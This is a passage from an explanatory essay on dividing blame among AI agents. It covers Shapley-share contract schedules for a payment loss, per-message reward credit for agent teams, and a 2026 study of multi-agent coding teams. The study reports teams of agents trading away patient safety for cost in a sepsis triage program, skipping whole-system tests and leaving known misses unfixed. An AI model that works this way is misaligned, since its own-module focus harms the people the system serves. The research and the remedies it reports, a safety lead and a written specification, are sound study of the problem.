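> If a payment goes to the wrong account, the parties use the log to identify which of them departed from the conduct described in Schedule 1 and divide the loss according to Schedule 2. A party that fails to keep its part of the log is considered at fault. If a party cannot pay its full share, the party that selected it pays the rest and may recover that amount from it later.

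Schedule 1 would say, for example, that the agent checks every invoice, the tool updates its records within a day, and the approver compares the bank details with those of earlier payments. Schedule 2 contains the Shapley shares for each combination of faults that can cause a loss in the harm table:

| Parties at fault | Agent's vendor | Tool's provider | Paying company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
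| Agent and tool | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Agent and approver | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| All three | 50% | 18.75% | 31.25% |

The percentages come from expected harm. If the parties also want the seriousness of misconduct to count, they can calculate the schedule with weighted Shapley values.

Now suppose that all three are at fault and the paying company loses €400,000. The vendor owes it €200,000, the tool's provider owes it €75,000, and it bears the remaining €125,000 itself. But the provider has only €30,000. There are several ways to cover the missing €45,000:

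| Who covers the shortfall | Agent's vendor | Tool's provider | Paying company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paying company, which already has the loss | €200,000 | €30,000 | €170,000 |
| The other two, in proportion to their shares | €227,692 | €30,000 | €142,308 |
| The other two, as if the tool's fault were background | €230,000 | €30,000 | €140,000 |
| The vendor, if it selected the tool | €245,000 | €30,000 | €125,000 |

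The first row applies if the contract has no term for shortfalls and each party owes only its own share. The third row uses the method for an excused party, which splits the tool's share two to one between the vendor and the paying company. The clause produces the last row if the vendor selected the tool and the first row if the paying company did. Either way, the company that selects the tool has a reason to pick a provider that can pay or is insured.

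Under a related arrangement in the European Union's directive, a manufacturer that builds software from a micro or small enterprise into its product can agree by contract to give up its claim against that supplier. This protects the supplier from a potentially ruinous claim by the manufacturer, but the victim can still sue the supplier directly.

At the prevention costs assumed earlier, these shares give the vendor too little reason to make its agent careful. The parties could instead use a negligence rule, under which the vendor pays the whole loss whenever its agent skips the check.

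### Training agents on their shares

Inside an organisation, shares can also serve as training signals. Developers usually train a language model by rewarding good outputs, but in a team of agents the score applies to the whole run. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* describes how to turn that score into a signal for each message, using one method for successes and another for failures.

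After a success, the method divides the score among the agents by the Shapley value and then divides each agent's credit among its messages. A judge, usually another language model, labels each message +1 if it advanced the agent's overall contribution, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against it. With *k* messages, a message with label *s* receives

agent's credit × [1/*k* + λ(*s* − average label)]

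where λ, at most 1/2, sets how much the labels matter. Suppose an agent has earned a credit of 0.6 with three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1. With λ at 1/2, they receive 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 0.6. If the agent had made the result worse and had a credit of −0.6, the signs would reverse, and the message that worked against its harmful contribution would earn 0.1.

After a failure, the total score is zero, so the agents' credits must add up to zero. The paper argues that this blurs responsibility and may penalise agents that tried to repair the damage. Its method therefore looks for the first message that put the run off track and pairs it with a better alternative, which the model can be trained to prefer. A second judge labels later messages by whether they helped repair the error.

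The case for a separate method for failures depends on how the developer scores them. If every failure scores zero, there is nothing to divide. But the developer can instead measure how much worse the result was than what careful agents would have achieved. In the payment example, this gives a harm of 120, which the Shapley value can divide.

The search for the first error can also fail. It repeatedly halves the log, so 50 messages need only about six checks, but it is reliable only if a run that has gone wrong stays wrong. The paper explicitly allows for repairs. If the agents repair one error and later make another, the search may report the second as the first.

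The paper reports no experiments, so there is no direct evidence that the combined method works. It cites later work on parts of the idea as support, but none of it combines the two methods. Results on related tasks are mixed. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Shapley values were only slightly better than leave-one-out scores for choosing which agent's prompt to improve. Even the best models often miss the decisive step in the Who&When logs, so a developer who relied on them would often train an agent to avoid the wrong message.

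### Naming an agent to answer for the whole

Improving each agent separately may not make a team safe, because every agent can do its own part while nobody checks the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the task if the program missed it. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both goals, because catching that many cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

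The teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 with the two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from how its model behaves as a single agent.

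Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

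This evidence is good but not conclusive. The researchers did not vary the three behaviours directly, and the AI model that labelled them had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support its labels with quotations. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The remedies differed in who was responsible and what that agent could do. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap in the sepsis task, and neither did having coders report concerns to the manager or review one another's work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked with three of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents with every model. In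 the news task, it left a sizeable gap only with Opus 4.6 (8 points).

The specification seems to work differently from the lead. On its own, it raised the sepsis score by 15 points without making agents test more or find more problems, probably by making their individual decisions more cautious. Since the two goals conflicted, every gain in safety also raised costs.

A team without a safety lead may have no party at fault. If each coder's reference behaviour is to complete its own module, all eight can do so and the finished program can still miss patients. The company that designed the team should then count as a party, and its reference behaviour should be to assign someone to test the whole system. If there is a lead, failing to test is the lead's fault, and its share should depend on what testing would have found and what the lead had the authority to change. A lead could rarely edit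 another vendor's code in a chain of agents from different companies, an arrangement Srinivasan and colleagues did not test.
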